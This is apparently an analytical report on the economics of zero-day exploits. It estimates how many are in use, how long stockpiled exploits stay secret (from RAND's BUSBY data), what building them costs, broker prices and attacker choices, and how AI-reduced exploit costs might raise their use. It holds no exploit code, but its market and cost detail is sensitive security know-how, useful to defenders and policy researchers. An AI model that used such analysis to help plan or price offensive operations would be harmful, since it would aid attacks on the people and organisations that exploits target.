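Suppose team A finds 60 zero-days in a year and team B finds 45, including 30 that team A also found. Team B has found half of team A's 60. If it is equally good at finding the ones team A missed, its 45 are half of all the zero-days in use, so the total is 90. Together the teams found 75 different zero-days, so both missed the other 15.

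*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out the conditions for this method. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to match cases reliably between the lists, the lists must be independent of each other, and each case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. CVE identifiers make matching fairly easy, but zero-day lists don't meet the last two conditions.

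If team B copies another 15 zero-days from team A's list, it now has 60, and 45 are on both lists. The estimated total falls to 80, and the number that neither team caught appears to fall from 15 to five, even though nobody has found anything new. If the teams specialise in different products, the estimate is too high instead. With only nine zero-days on both of the original lists, it would be 300. Both problems are well known in public-health studies. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* explains that positive dependence between lists makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high.

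Even if two teams work separately, their estimate can be too low when some zero-days are harder for both to catch. Suppose attackers use 200 zero-days, 100 in well-monitored products and 100 on edge devices. Each team independently catches 60 of the first group and 10 of the second. Each list then has 70 entries, about 37 of them shared, and the formula gives about 132 instead of 200. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that researchers with only two lists cannot test whether the lists are independent.

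The public zero-day lists overlap too much for the formula to give a reliable total. Jibunoh and colleagues found 354 of Project Zero's 380 entries among the 892 on ZERO-DAY.cz. The formula would put the total at about 958, only 40 more than the 918 flaws on the two lists combined. But both lists contain only publicly reported flaws, so at best the formula estimates how many published zero-days they both missed, not how many were never disclosed. GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* compares several lists of known-exploited flaws and finds that 49 percent of the flaws they share have the same listing date, often because one list mirrors another.

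Bilge and Dumitras's results come closer to meeting the method's requirements, because their automated search did not start from the analysts' list of zero-days. Seven of the 18 flaws it found were already recognised as zero-days. If all seven were among the analysts' 43, the estimated total for 2008 to 2011 is about 111, roughly twice the 54 that the analysts and the search found between them. The estimate could be too low, because both relied on Symantec's knowledge of malware, or too high, because the analysts also caught kinds of attack that the search could not detect. It also excludes flaws that were still secret.

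A company can run a fairer test on its own software. *Vulnerability Forecasting (2020)* describes having one team look for flaws without fixing them, then checking how many of the same flaws a second team finds. Defenders cannot run this test on exploits that attackers keep secret.

### How far detection could hold the count steady

From 2015 to 2020, Project Zero's yearly count stayed between 12 and 28. Stone warned at the time that the steady count might or might not mean defenders were keeping pace with attackers. The count more than doubled in 2021, when vendors began to find and disclose more cases. Weak detection and disclosure had probably kept the earlier counts low.

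It is harder for the count to stay steady while attackers use more and more zero-days, because the share that defenders catch would have to fall fast enough to offset the growth. If use grew by 20 percent a year, it would double in about four years, and the share caught would have to halve in that time. Better monitoring, greater openness from vendors and more complete recovery of exploit chains all tend to raise that share.

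If attackers move towards poorly monitored equipment, the share of zero-days caught could fall. Suppose defenders catch 40 percent of zero-days in well-monitored products and 10 percent of those in edge devices. If attackers use 200 in well-monitored products and 100 in edge devices, the count is 80 plus 10, or 90. If they later use 150 and 300, the count is 60 plus 30, again 90, although total use has risen by half. Google counted 22 enterprise zero-days in 2022 and 43 in 2025, which suggests some movement in this direction. But that category also includes well-monitored software, and investigators may have looked harder at appliances.

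A fall in the share of zero-days detected could therefore have hidden a moderate rise in their use since 2021, but a very large rise would be much harder to hide. If defenders now catch 30 percent of zero-days and cheap exploits led attackers to use ten times as many, the share caught would have to fall to 3 percent to keep the count level. For that to happen, either attackers would have to get far better at hiding just as less experienced groups began using zero-days, or investigators would have to have so many cases that they stopped identifying the flaws behind most of them.

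## Exploit stockpiles, prices and the people who build exploits

If attackers did not use many more zero-days after 2021, one reason may be that too few people could build the exploits. The best evidence on this comes from the exploit trade itself. One group let outsiders study its exploits, brokers advertise what they will pay, and some people who build and sell exploits have given interviews.

### The case for a shortage of skill

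For *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025), DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about thirty people in and around the trade to compare how the United States and China obtain exploits. Several estimated that thousands of people worldwide can find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, but that those who could learn to do it well number in the low hundreds. Three said that an exploit for a widely used product may take 6 to 18 months of full-time work. The study discloses that one of the three is the author's husband, who manages a US military research programme on automating exploit chains.

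Suppose 200 people do this work well and each finishes one exploit every six to 18 months. Together they produce 133 to 400 a year. Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, so attackers would be using, and losing to detection, a large part of that output. They could not use many more without more people, so the yearly count would follow the size of the workforce.

Skill also seems to vary widely between individuals. RAND's records list 204 exploits by 21 researchers at BUSBY, the group it studied. Three of them wrote 92 (45 percent), while the ten least productive wrote 15 in total. The records omit some recent exploits, so they understate the output of newer staff. Payments for reporting flaws are concentrated too. Ten of the more than 26,000 people on the platform Bugcrowd had earned 23 percent of all the money it had paid out.

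A large pool of beginners therefore doesn't guarantee many experts. By 2024 Bugcrowd had over 200,000 hackers, of whom 78 percent were self-taught and 58 percent were under 25. Companies recruit from such platforms and from hacking competitions, but DeSombre Bernsen reports that most researchers leave for safer security work within ten years. Exploit researchers have irregular incomes, and foreign intelligence services try to recruit them or steal their tools. At BUSBY, researchers with more than one recorded exploit averaged four and a half years between their first and last.

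Prices for the hardest exploits have also risen severalfold since 2016, as one would expect if buyers were competing for the work of a few specialists. But this argument assumes that attackers use most of the exploits these specialists build. Testing that assumption requires knowing how many exploits a group builds and how long it can keep them.

### What BUSBY's records contain

RAND obtained the records through a research contact. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, BUSBY's members work in both the grey market, which supplies governments and their contractors, and the white market, where researchers report flaws to software makers to fix. The records cover 207 exploits and leave out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

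Three analysts spent a week going through the code and its documentation. They looked for the dates when BUSBY judged a flaw worth exploiting, when it had a reliable exploit, and when an outsider made the flaw public, if anyone had. They spent another 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching public databases and mailing lists. They treated a flaw as public even if someone had described it only as an ordinary bug. As of March 2016, the exploits had the following status:

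| What had happened to the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in a product that still got updates | 66 |
| Still secret, in a product that no longer got updates | 13 |
| An outsider found it and the vendor issued a security fix | 69 |
| An outsider described it without calling it a security flaw | 6 |
| BUSBY disclosed it | 8 |
| A change to the code happened to remove it | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

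After 14 years, outsiders had made public only 75 of the 207, a little over a third.

RAND looked for similar records elsewhere, but only BUSBY provided any. RAND considers these records fairly representative of what a sophisticated government might hold, but warns against applying the results to different kinds of collections. The records cover flaws in products from 64 vendors, but they end in 2016 and include few of the simple flaws found in network appliances.

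### How long an exploit lasts

Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only those that were no longer secret would understate how long exploits last. RAND therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients outlive a trial. It included the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and had either stayed secret or become public through outsiders. Half stayed secret for at least 5.07 years. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years.

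The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. This average includes RAND's estimate of how long the surviving exploits would last, which assumes that each faces the same risk of discovery every year. No type of flaw lasted significantly longer than the others, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference.

The 6.9-year figure measures how long a flaw stays secret. An exploit probably works against an up-to-date target for less time than that, because code changes in new versions can break it. The calculation leaves out the 21 exploits that stopped working this way, and several developers told RAND that most of their exploits end like this.

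RAND also found that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.76 percent of a stockpile in a year. That rate doesn't fit well with the average life of 6.9 years. If every exploit faces the same yearly risk, a 6.9-year average means losing about 13.5 percent a year, and a 5.76 percent loss would mean an average life of about 17 years. Part of the gap comes from the yearly rate covering a wider set of exploits, including those of uncertain status. The rate is also a median across years, so years with heavy losses have little effect on it. The average life is the better figure for estimating how many exploits a group holds.

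The rediscovery rate measures how often people who publish flaws find the same ones as BUSBY. Governments would rather know how often rival governments find the same flaws they do. RAND uses the first rate as a guide to the second, but calls this a weak assumption. DeSombre Bernsen writes that researchers now find the same flaws more often because they study products from the same few companies.

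Exploits bought from outsiders may not last as long. BUSBY bought nine. Code changes removed two, and the flaws in the other seven became public after an average of 521 days. Seven cases are weak evidence, but a seller or broker who supplies several customers increases the chance that someone will expose the exploit.

A later RAND study of flaws with CVE records found that they lasted about three years on average in IT infrastructure and less in other software. Every flaw with a CVE record is already public, so the sample leaves out those that stay secret longest. Three years is still a useful low estimate to compare with 6.9 years.

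### The cost of finding and weaponising a flaw

RAND put the labour cost of an average exploit at about $30,000. It took a developer's salary of $150,000, added 40 percent for the employer's other costs, and divided by 261 working days, which gives about $805 a day. It then multiplied this by the time needed to find a flaw and to turn it into a reliable exploit. The build time comes from BUSBY's records. The records don't cover search time, so RAND relied on interviews, in which estimates ranged from two weeks to three months. Split by stage, the calculation is:

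| Stage | Calendar days | Working days | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 30 | 21.45 | $17,259 |
| Weaponising it | 22 | 15.73 | $12,656 |
| Total | 52 | 37.18 | $29,915 |

On these figures, weaponisation accounts for 42 percent of the labour. But 22 days is only the median build time. Developers finished almost a third of the exploits within a week, while about one in ten took more than 90 days and one took 955. RAND's published distribution implies a mean of at least 40 days, which would make weaponising slower than finding if developers worked throughout that time. They probably didn't, since some exploits sat untouched until a customer wanted them or another bug no longer blocked them. Weaponisation's share of the work was therefore around half, though this estimate is very uncertain.

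The $30,000 figure is a minimum because it leaves out equipment, the work of keeping an exploit running on new versions, and searches that find nothing. Developers typically search a product for a week to a month, then hand it to a colleague or put it aside, and may repeat this two or three times before giving up. Income from successful exploits has to pay for those searches and for work on flaws that never become full exploits. In BUSBY, 14 percent of entries had got no further than a proof of concept.

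### How hardening used up labour

BUSBY-era developers needed about 52 days to find and weaponise a flaw. The six to 18 months reported in DeSombre Bernsen's interviews is three and a half to ten times as long. The two estimates cover different work, because BUSBY's targets included easy ones and the later estimate is for widely used products. Even so, better protection probably accounts for much of the difference. DeSombre Bernsen writes that attackers now often need an exploit chain to achieve anything on a modern business system. For each additional link, they have to find another flaw, then build and test another exploit.

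In 2016, many exploit developers were already telling RAND that reliable exploits were becoming harder to write, because vendors were patching better and new mitigations blocked whole classes of flaws at once. Getting past some of Microsoft's protections could require a separate exploit, which added to the research time. Finding a usable flaw in an operating system's kernel often took at least three or four weeks of reading code.

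Scarce labour and harder targets are therefore partly the same explanation, because harder targets reduce the number of exploits each skilled person can finish. If an exploit takes four times as long and the workforce stays the same size, output falls by three-quarters. But the number of zero-days caught in end-user products did not fall steadily between 2022 and 2025. If the work kept getting slower over those years, either the workforce grew, attackers used more of the exploits they had, or defenders caught a larger share.

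### What buyers offer

Around 2016, most exploits sold to governments went for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for up to $300,000, according to RAND. A full chain for the iPhone rarely reached $1 million. Offers have since risen considerably, judging by figures from Crowdfense, which buys exploits, and from Apple's reward programme.

| Buyer and product | Earlier maximum | Later maximum |
|---|---|---|
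| Crowdfense, phone exploit chain needing no action by the victim | $3 million (2019) | $9 million (2024) |
| Apple, reward for reporting a flaw | $200,000 (2016) | $2 million (2025) |

The Crowdfense figures come from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The $9 million was for an attack delivered by text message. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists other 2024 offers of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, up to $5 million for Android, $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp or iMessage, up to $3.5 million for Safari and up to $3 million for Chrome. Apple's later figure, from Schneier's *Apple's Bug Bounty Program* (2025), is for an exploit that requires no action by the victim.

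Crowdfense's top offer rose by about 25 percent a year and Apple's by about 29 percent. Crowdfense pays for exclusive use of a working exploit that stays secret, while Apple pays to learn about the flaw and fix it. Since both raised their offers so much, the increase is unlikely to be only one broker's advertising. Pesoli and colleagues cite industry participants who attributed the higher prices to the greater complexity of the work and the time it takes.

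Rising demand could have had the same effect. If many people could build these exploits, higher demand would mainly lead to more exploits, and competition would hold the price down. When the price triples but the number caught stays fairly level, it suggests that supply could not expand easily, which supports the labour explanation. But this evidence concerns the most expensive products, and Crowdfense's offers started at $10,000, according to Security Affairs.

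### Why an asking price is not a production cost

An advertised maximum doesn't prove that anyone has been paid that much. Crowdfense's 2024 programme had a total budget of $30 million, enough for four to six iPhone exploits at its advertised prices. Sellers and brokers told RAND that people in the trade often exaggerate prices to anyone who might publish them. Published prices can also be too low. One firm said it charged three to five times what the broker Zerodium listed.

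Much of what the final customer pays for an exploit may not reach the researcher who found the flaw. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good flaw for $100,000, and that a customer might eventually pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. The exploit may pass through several middlemen, each adding a margin. The buyer often doesn't know who found the flaw, and the researcher doesn't know how many governments have bought it.

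Pesoli and colleagues separate an exploit's price from its production cost. In their model, the price depends on how useful the exploit is to the buyer, how scarce it is, whether the sale is exclusive, the legal risks and the available alternatives. Production cost limits supply but does not set the price. A government that can reach an important target only through an iPhone may pay millions for an exploit that a developer built in a week.

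By a rough calculation, the price offered for an exploit chain can be well above the cost of the labour to build it. Suppose a phone chain needs three exploits and each takes one person 18 months, the longest time in DeSombre Bernsen's range. The chain would take four and a half person-years and cost $945,000 at RAND's labour rate. Doubling the rate to allow for higher pay today raises the cost to $1.9 million, still well below the $5 million that Crowdfense offered at the bottom of its iPhone range. The difference has to cover failed projects and middlemen, but it may also include a premium for rare skill.

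A gap of that size would normally attract new sellers until the price fell. A shortage of people able to do the work or a lack of access to buyers could prevent this. If AI reduced only the labour cost, exploit prices might fall less than production costs while trusted sellers remained scarce.

### Exploits without buyers

Exploits are hard to sell, despite their high prices. DeSombre Bernsen explains that a seller needs an existing government contract or the right personal contact, which usually means having recently worked for a government. Large US defence contractors employ many former officials and pass some of the work to small specialist firms. Hackers abroad who lack such contacts generally sell through middlemen. A small firm may depend on one or two sales a year to pay its staff.

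Selling exploits was still a hard business in 2016. RAND reports that about two dozen companies sold them to the US government and its allies, and the number was falling. One research group got only 6 or 7 percent of its revenue from exploits and earned most of the rest from consulting and selling tools. Another lost money on its exploit work in 2015 but continued because its staff enjoyed it. One team preferred its exploits to stop working after 18 months so that customers would need to buy new ones.

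One team estimated that half of its exploits went unsold, although another said it sold 99 percent. Some buyers limited how many flaws they could hold for each system, and paid developers to keep further exploits in reserve. This suggests that demand was limited for at least some products, and that governments did not want every exploit that skilled people could produce.

Firms that sold exploits spent most of that revenue on their researchers, which suggests that skilled people were their scarcest resource. Skilled people can be scarce even when there are spare exploits, because exploits are not interchangeable. An agency that needs to break into an iPhone cannot use a spare exploit for an old Windows server.

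The shortage of suitable people may also differ between countries, so a shortage in the United States does not establish one worldwide. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that China's domestic supply of hackers is far larger than that of the United States. Chinese agencies hire many companies on shorter contracts and keep exploiting flaws after a patch appears. US agencies insist on very reliable and stealthy exploits, which take longer to develop and test.

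### How many exploits the trade could hold

The number of exploits a team holds depends on how many it finishes and how long they last. If both are steady, the number settles at:

**exploits held = exploits finished per year × average life in years**

If a team finishes five exploits a year and each stays usable for an average of 6.9 years, its reserve eventually levels off at about 35. If each exploit faces the same risk of being lost every year, a team that starts with none has about 18 after five years and 26 after ten. With an average life of three years, the reserve would level off at 15.

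BUSBY's own figures fit this formula. It built 207 exploits in about 14 years, or 15 a year, so the formula predicts that about 89 would still be secret at the end. The actual number was 79, plus some of the 24 whose status is uncertain. The 6.9-year average comes from the same records, so this match does not independently confirm it.

The same method gives a rough world total. The first row of the table below starts from the 1,200 to 12,000 exploits a year implied by estimates given to RAND. The second uses BUSBY's recorded output of 204 exploits over about 81 researcher-years, or about 2.5 per researcher-year. The third uses the slower rate from DeSombre Bernsen's interviews and the assumed workforce of 200.

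| Basis | Skilled people | Exploits each per year | World output per year | Held, at 6.9 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates given to RAND | 300–3,000 | 4 | 1,200–12,000 | 8,300–83,000 |
| BUSBY's recorded output | 300–3,000 | 2.5 | 750–7,500 | 5,200–52,000 |
| DeSombre Bernsen's interviews | 200 | 0.67–2 | 133–400 | 920–2,800 |

Even the lowest stock, 920, is about ten times the number of zero-days that Google counted in 2025. With an average life of three years, that stock would be 400, still more than four times Google's count.

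The figures could be too high because some of the people counted work for software makers and report what they find, two governments may hold the same flaw, and many exploits will be for products that nobody currently wants to attack. But the estimates also leave out some exploits, because the last row excludes the thousands of less skilled people who can write one, many of whom could exploit a simple flaw in a network appliance.

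So the simplest labour explanation, that attackers use nearly every exploit skilled people can build, is probably wrong. Labour could still limit the count indirectly if attackers save the exploits that take longest to replace, such as iPhone chains.

### How quickly cheaper exploits would raise the count

If AI took over all the work of weaponising flaws but didn't help to find them, a team would need 30 days for each exploit instead of 52, on RAND's figures, so it could build about 1.7 times as many. The increase would be bigger if weaponising were a larger part of the job. If it took 40 days without AI, rather than 22, the team could build 2.3 times as many. In a well-protected product where it took four-fifths of the time, the team could build five times as many.

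The effect on the yearly count depends on how soon attackers use the exploits they build. If they use new exploits immediately and defenders catch the same share as before, a count of 90 would rise to about 156 with 1.7 times the output, or 210 with 2.3 times. Both are above the range of 26 to 140 that ordinary variation could produce.

If attackers instead use a fixed share each year of a reserve of exploits that last an average of 6.9 years, the count would rise much more slowly. A year of building 1.7 times as many exploits would enlarge the reserve by only about 10 percent and raise the count from 90 to 99. Building 2.3 times as many would raise it to about 106. Both increases would be indistinguishable from normal year-to-year variation, and the count would take almost five years to get halfway to its new level.

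## How attackers choose between new exploits and cheaper methods

The yearly count may have stayed level because attackers already had all the zero-days they wanted. Some developers had unsold exploits, which supports this explanation. But the number of exploits an attacker wants depends on the price. A ransomware gang that would not pay $1 million for an exploit might use one that cost $1,000.

"Attackers had no need for more" can therefore mean two things. Attackers may have run out of targets that call for a zero-day, in which case they would use no more even if exploits were free. Or stolen passwords and old flaws may have been cheaper than zero-days, in which case attackers would switch to zero-days if these became cheap enough, and the count would rise.

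### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe an attacker who builds a new exploit only when the old ones no longer earn enough. Their model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of computers through known flaws. The attacker already has an exploit that works on some share of machines, and the share shrinks as owners install patches. A new exploit has a large fixed cost, but keeping it running afterwards costs almost nothing. The attacker puts off building it as long as:

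**cost of the exploit ÷ (revenue per machine × number of machines) > added share of machines × δ ÷ (λ + δ)**

The added share consists of machines that the new exploit would reach and the old one does not. λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. Faster patching makes the right-hand side smaller because the newly reached machines stay vulnerable for less time.

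Suppose there are a million machines worth $1 each to the attacker, an exploit costs $100,000, and λ is four times δ. The left-hand side is 0.1 and the fraction on the right is 0.2, so the attacker waits unless the new exploit would add more than half of the machines. If the exploit cost 40 percent less, the threshold would fall to 30 percent of the machines, and if it cost nothing, any addition would be enough. In this model, attackers use every available flaw only when exploits are free, though security planners often assume an all-powerful attacker who always does.

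The rule also implies that a mass attacker needs only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second would not reach any more machines. To test this, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, which they collected in 2013. They examined about 2.3 million pairs of successive attacks. The model predicts that the second attack will most often use the same flaw as the first, less often a different flaw in another version of the same software, and least often a different flaw in the same version.

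For every type of software, pairs of attacks that used the same exploit were the most common. Even when the two attacks came 1,000 days apart, about 20 percent of pairs used the same exploit. The rest of the predicted order held for plug-ins, but for server software the other two kinds of pair were too close to rank.

Internet Explorer was an exception to the rule, because attackers often used two different flaws in version 7. A single pair of flaws accounted for the whole exception. The public exploit for one was essentially the other's code, rearranged and with different variable names, so the second exploit took almost no work to build. One pair is thin evidence, but it is a case of attackers adding an exploit they hardly needed because it took so little work.

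Attackers also seem to find smaller groups of victims worth attacking when a flaw is easy to exploit. When the second flaw in a pair was easy to exploit, the attacks hit roughly 27 to 37 percent fewer machines, depending on the statistical method. The model predicts this, because an attacker who has spent less needs fewer victims to profit. But the model explains only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines attackers hit.

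Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of exploit developers could produce the same pattern, but they doubt this explanation because several sellers compete in underground markets and their exploits stay in use for a long time. If they are right, mass attackers used few flaws mainly because they had little reason to use more.

The data cover n-days, for which building the exploit is most of the fixed cost. A zero-day attacker also has to find the flaw. AI that only builds exploits would therefore cut the cost of an n-day attack by a larger proportion than that of a zero-day attack. Mass attackers would probably respond first by exploiting more of the flaws that vendors have already disclosed.

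### Attacks that work but do not pay

Many insecure habits never lead to harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. An attacker who knows the name of someone's dog may occasionally get into that person's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. As a result, many attacks that would work on some people never happen.

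Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, treats an attack as profitable only if the average gain exceeds the average cost. The average gain includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. To choose targets well enough, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everyone else.

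A free exploit would loosen this condition but not remove it. Suppose each attempt costs $100, of which $40 is its share of the cost of building the exploit, and each success earns $2,000. The attacker breaks even when one attempt in 20 succeeds. If the exploit were free, each attempt would cost $60, and the attacker would break even when about one in 33 succeeds. The attacker would still need a sign that was 300 times more common among profitable victims than among other people.

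Herley's argument is now partly out of date. Herley considered it very hard to turn access into money, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers and criminals could buy a thousand infected computers for $100 to $180. Ransomware changed that, since a company may pay a large sum to get its files back. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) treats the cost of running a ransom attack as relatively low, because criminals can get ready-made tools.

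These models also apply only to attackers who want money, and criminals account for a minority of the zero-days that Google attributes to anyone. Spyware vendors want money too, but they earn it from governments, which judge an attack by the information it yields. Profitability therefore explains little directly about most of the zero-days in the count.

### Choosing the cheapest reliable way in

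Spies and criminals can both choose between methods. Pesoli and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to tamper with a public library of software packages. The attacker could look for a zero-day in the library's servers, but that could take months and produce nothing usable. It may be easier to buy a maintainer's stolen password, send the maintainer a phishing message, recruit an insider or set up a fake company.

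Pesoli and colleagues make this argument in words. Their cost formulas cover the work of defenders, and they state that they do not model demand or how it responds to price. A simple way to compare methods is:

**expected cost per successful entry = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success**

If an exploit costs $300,000 and works nine times in ten, the attacker pays about $333,000 per success. If a stolen login costs $5,000 and works one time in five, the attacker pays $25,000 per success. Cutting the exploit's price by 40 percent lowers its cost per success to $200,000, still eight times that of the login. The attacker has no reason to switch from stolen logins to the exploit until the exploit costs less than $22,500, a fall of more than 92 percent.

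That comparison is based on a single use of the exploit, and an exploit that works on hundreds of servers costs much less per victim. There may also be no cheaper method. A government that wants to read messages on a careful dissident's phone may have no password to buy, and a phishing message could warn the target. The price of stolen logins therefore probably affects demand for phone exploits much less than it affects demand for exploits against company networks.

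### How intruders get in

Reports on break-ins give a rough idea of how often intruders use each method. The best-known is the US telecoms company Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the newest edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, and exploited flaws are the most common way in for the first time in the report's 19-year history. The table shows each method's share in that edition, as reported by Security Point Break (2026), alongside figures from Verizon's previous edition and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025*, as cited by Pesoli and colleagues.

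| Report | Exploited flaws | Stolen credentials | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2025 edition | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| Verizon, 2026 edition | 31% | 13% | |
| Mandiant, *M-Trends 2025* | 33% | 16% | 14% |

AI is unlikely to explain the rise in Verizon's figure, because the data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to find vulnerabilities, as Help Net Security notes. Verizon attributes the rise to slow patching. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's known-exploited list, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days. In the work-averse model, slower patching keeps old exploits profitable for longer, but it would also do so for new ones.

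Other investigators rank the methods differently. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) reports that phishing was still the most common way in among the cases handled by Cisco's Talos security team. *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware* (Palmer, 2026) describes research by the security company Sophos in which attacks on logins had overtaken software flaws as a way to deliver ransomware. But in Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), the share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited external service rose from 14 to 28 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

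#### Why the shares differ

Some of the disagreement arises because each company sees different break-ins. Mandiant, Talos and Beazley Security count their own cases. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) uses data from many contributors, including police forces, national response teams and investigation firms, and contrasts that breadth with reports from single vendors. A firm that mostly helps large organisations after espionage will see a different mix of attacks from one that mostly helps small businesses after ransomware.

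The reports also categorize attacks differently. Sophos groups phishing, password guessing and other attacks on logins together. In Verizon's 2025 edition, stolen credentials and phishing together make up 38 percent, far more than exploited flaws. In Mandiant's figures they make up 30 percent, slightly less than exploited flaws. Verizon's credential figure fell from 22 to 13 percent partly because Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to get information or access.

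The share of break-ins that began with an exploited flaw also depends on whether the total includes cases with no known point of entry. Suppose a firm investigates 100 break-ins, finds that 20 began with an exploited flaw, and never learns how 40 began. Exploited flaws account for 20 percent of all its cases but 33 percent of those with a known point of entry. Mandiant and Beazley Security both count only cases with a known point of entry. If investigators fail to find the point of entry more often in zero-day attacks than in phishing attacks, even these firms' shares for exploited flaws are too low.

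None of these figures separates zero-days from n-days, so they cannot show how often attackers used a zero-day, but they do show that intruders have many other ways in. Verizon found that more than two-thirds of breaches began without an exploited flaw, and many of the rest will have involved flaws that already had patches. Pesoli and colleagues caution that attackers often save their best exploits for targets that seldom appear in ordinary breach data. The figures are therefore better evidence about criminals attacking companies than about governments spying on phones.

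### What an attacker loses by using an exploit

An attacker who already has an exploit may still choose a stolen password, because every use of the exploit risks exposing it. Herley notes that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide, and that it alerts defenders and rival attackers. For an attacker with a secret exploit, the expected cost of that risk is:

**exposure cost of one use = chance that the use exposes the exploit × loss if it does**

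Suppose an exploit would cost $2 million to replace and each use has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. Each use then has an expected cost of $100,000, so the exploit isn't worth using on a target worth $80,000, even if running it costs nothing more. If AI cut the replacement cost by 40 percent, the expected cost per use would fall to $60,000 and the attack would become worthwhile. Cheaper replacements could therefore lead attackers to use more of the exploits they already hold.

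The loss can be much larger than the price of a new exploit, because a patch may also cut off access to people the attacker is already watching. If that access is worth another $3 million, the exposure cost is $250,000 per use, and a replacement exploit that is 40 percent cheaper reduces it only to $210,000. An attacker with several spare exploits for the same phone loses less, because it can resume surveillance sooner.

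An exploit can also lose its value while an attacker holds it back, because someone else may find the flaw. At the average life of 6.9 years in RAND's data, an exploit worth $2 million loses about $270,000 of its expected value in a year. If AI helped others find the same flaws and halved that average life, the yearly loss would be about $500,000. Attackers would then have more reason to use an exploit soon, as the article in IT Brief New Zealand argued.

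A gang that steals files from every vulnerable server in a few days has little reason to use an exploit sparingly. It expects the vendor to patch the flaw soon afterwards, so it tries to reach as many victims as possible first. Once the attack has begun, the gang loses little if the exploit is discovered, because it doesn't plan to use it again.

If attackers use each zero-day more often, the number caught can rise even if the number in use stays the same. Suppose each attack has an independent 2 percent chance of leading defenders to the exploit. Defenders would catch about 18 percent of exploits used on ten targets each, and 64 percent of those used on 50. The count could therefore more than triple just because attackers became less careful and used each exploit on 50 targets instead of ten.

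### If building the exploit were free

How much AI saves an attacker depends first on what share of an operation's cost goes to building the exploit. If that share is 40 percent, making that work free cuts the total cost by 40 percent. The attacker still has to find the flaw, choose targets, run servers, avoid detection and use what it steals.

The number of extra operations then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in cost. If the elasticity stays the same at every price:

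**new number of operations ÷ old number = (new cost ÷ old cost)^(−elasticity)**

The elasticities in the table are assumptions, chosen to represent a weak, a moderate and a strong response.

| Attacker | Assumed elasticity | Extra operations if building is 10% of cost | Extra operations if building is 40% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State espionage group | 0.2 | 2% | 11% |
| Spyware vendor | 0.5 | 5% | 29% |
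| Ransomware gang | 2 | 23% | 178% |

Cheaper exploits alone would not let a state espionage group do much more. Its government sets its tasks, and it needs operators to maintain its access and translators and analysts to read what it collects.

A spyware vendor's customers could watch more people, but they still face legal and political risks. They also respond to the vendor's price rather than its costs. If the vendor passed on only half of a 40 percent cost saving, the price would fall by 20 percent and operations would rise by about 12 percent, instead of the 29 percent if it passed on the full saving.

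Ransomware gangs have the most reason to expand, because they can turn extra attacks into extra income. But Help Net Security describes ransomware groups buying stolen logins from access brokers, criminals who specialise in breaking into networks and selling the access. For those gangs, building exploits is a small part of the cost of a typical attack, so the 10 percent column is closer to their situation. The 40 percent column fits a gang that already builds its own zero-day exploits.

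Forty percent is probably too high for most other attackers too. By RAND's figures, weaponisation takes 42 percent of the labour needed to find a flaw and turn it into an exploit, but that labour is only part of an operation. If the finished exploit accounts for half the cost of an operation, weaponisation accounts for about 21 percent.

These increases can be turned into a yearly count using Google's attributions for 2025, which linked 18 zero-days to spyware vendors, 15 to state espionage groups and 9 to criminals. This assumes that each group's use of zero-days rises in proportion to its operations, that the unattributed cases have the same mix of users, and that defenders catch the same share as before. The count would rise from 90 to about 97 if building the exploit were 10 percent of the cost, and to about 139 if it were 40 percent. Both are within the range of 26 to 140 that ordinary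 variation could produce.

In the higher case, criminals account for about 70 percent of the increase, although they used only about a fifth of the zero-days that Google attributed. The size of the increase therefore depends mostly on how criminals respond. It would be smaller if they attacked more victims with the same zero-days.

### Whether low prices would bring in new users

A price elasticity estimated from past behaviour could badly underestimate the effect of a very large fall in cost, because past users were the ones who could afford exploits. Suppose 20 groups would each pay up to $1 million for an exploit, another 200 would pay up to $100,000, and another 5,000 would pay up to $5,000. At a price of $500,000, there are 20 users. A 40 percent cut, to $300,000, adds none, so demand appears not to respond to price. At $50,000 there are 220 users, and at $4,000 there are 5,220.

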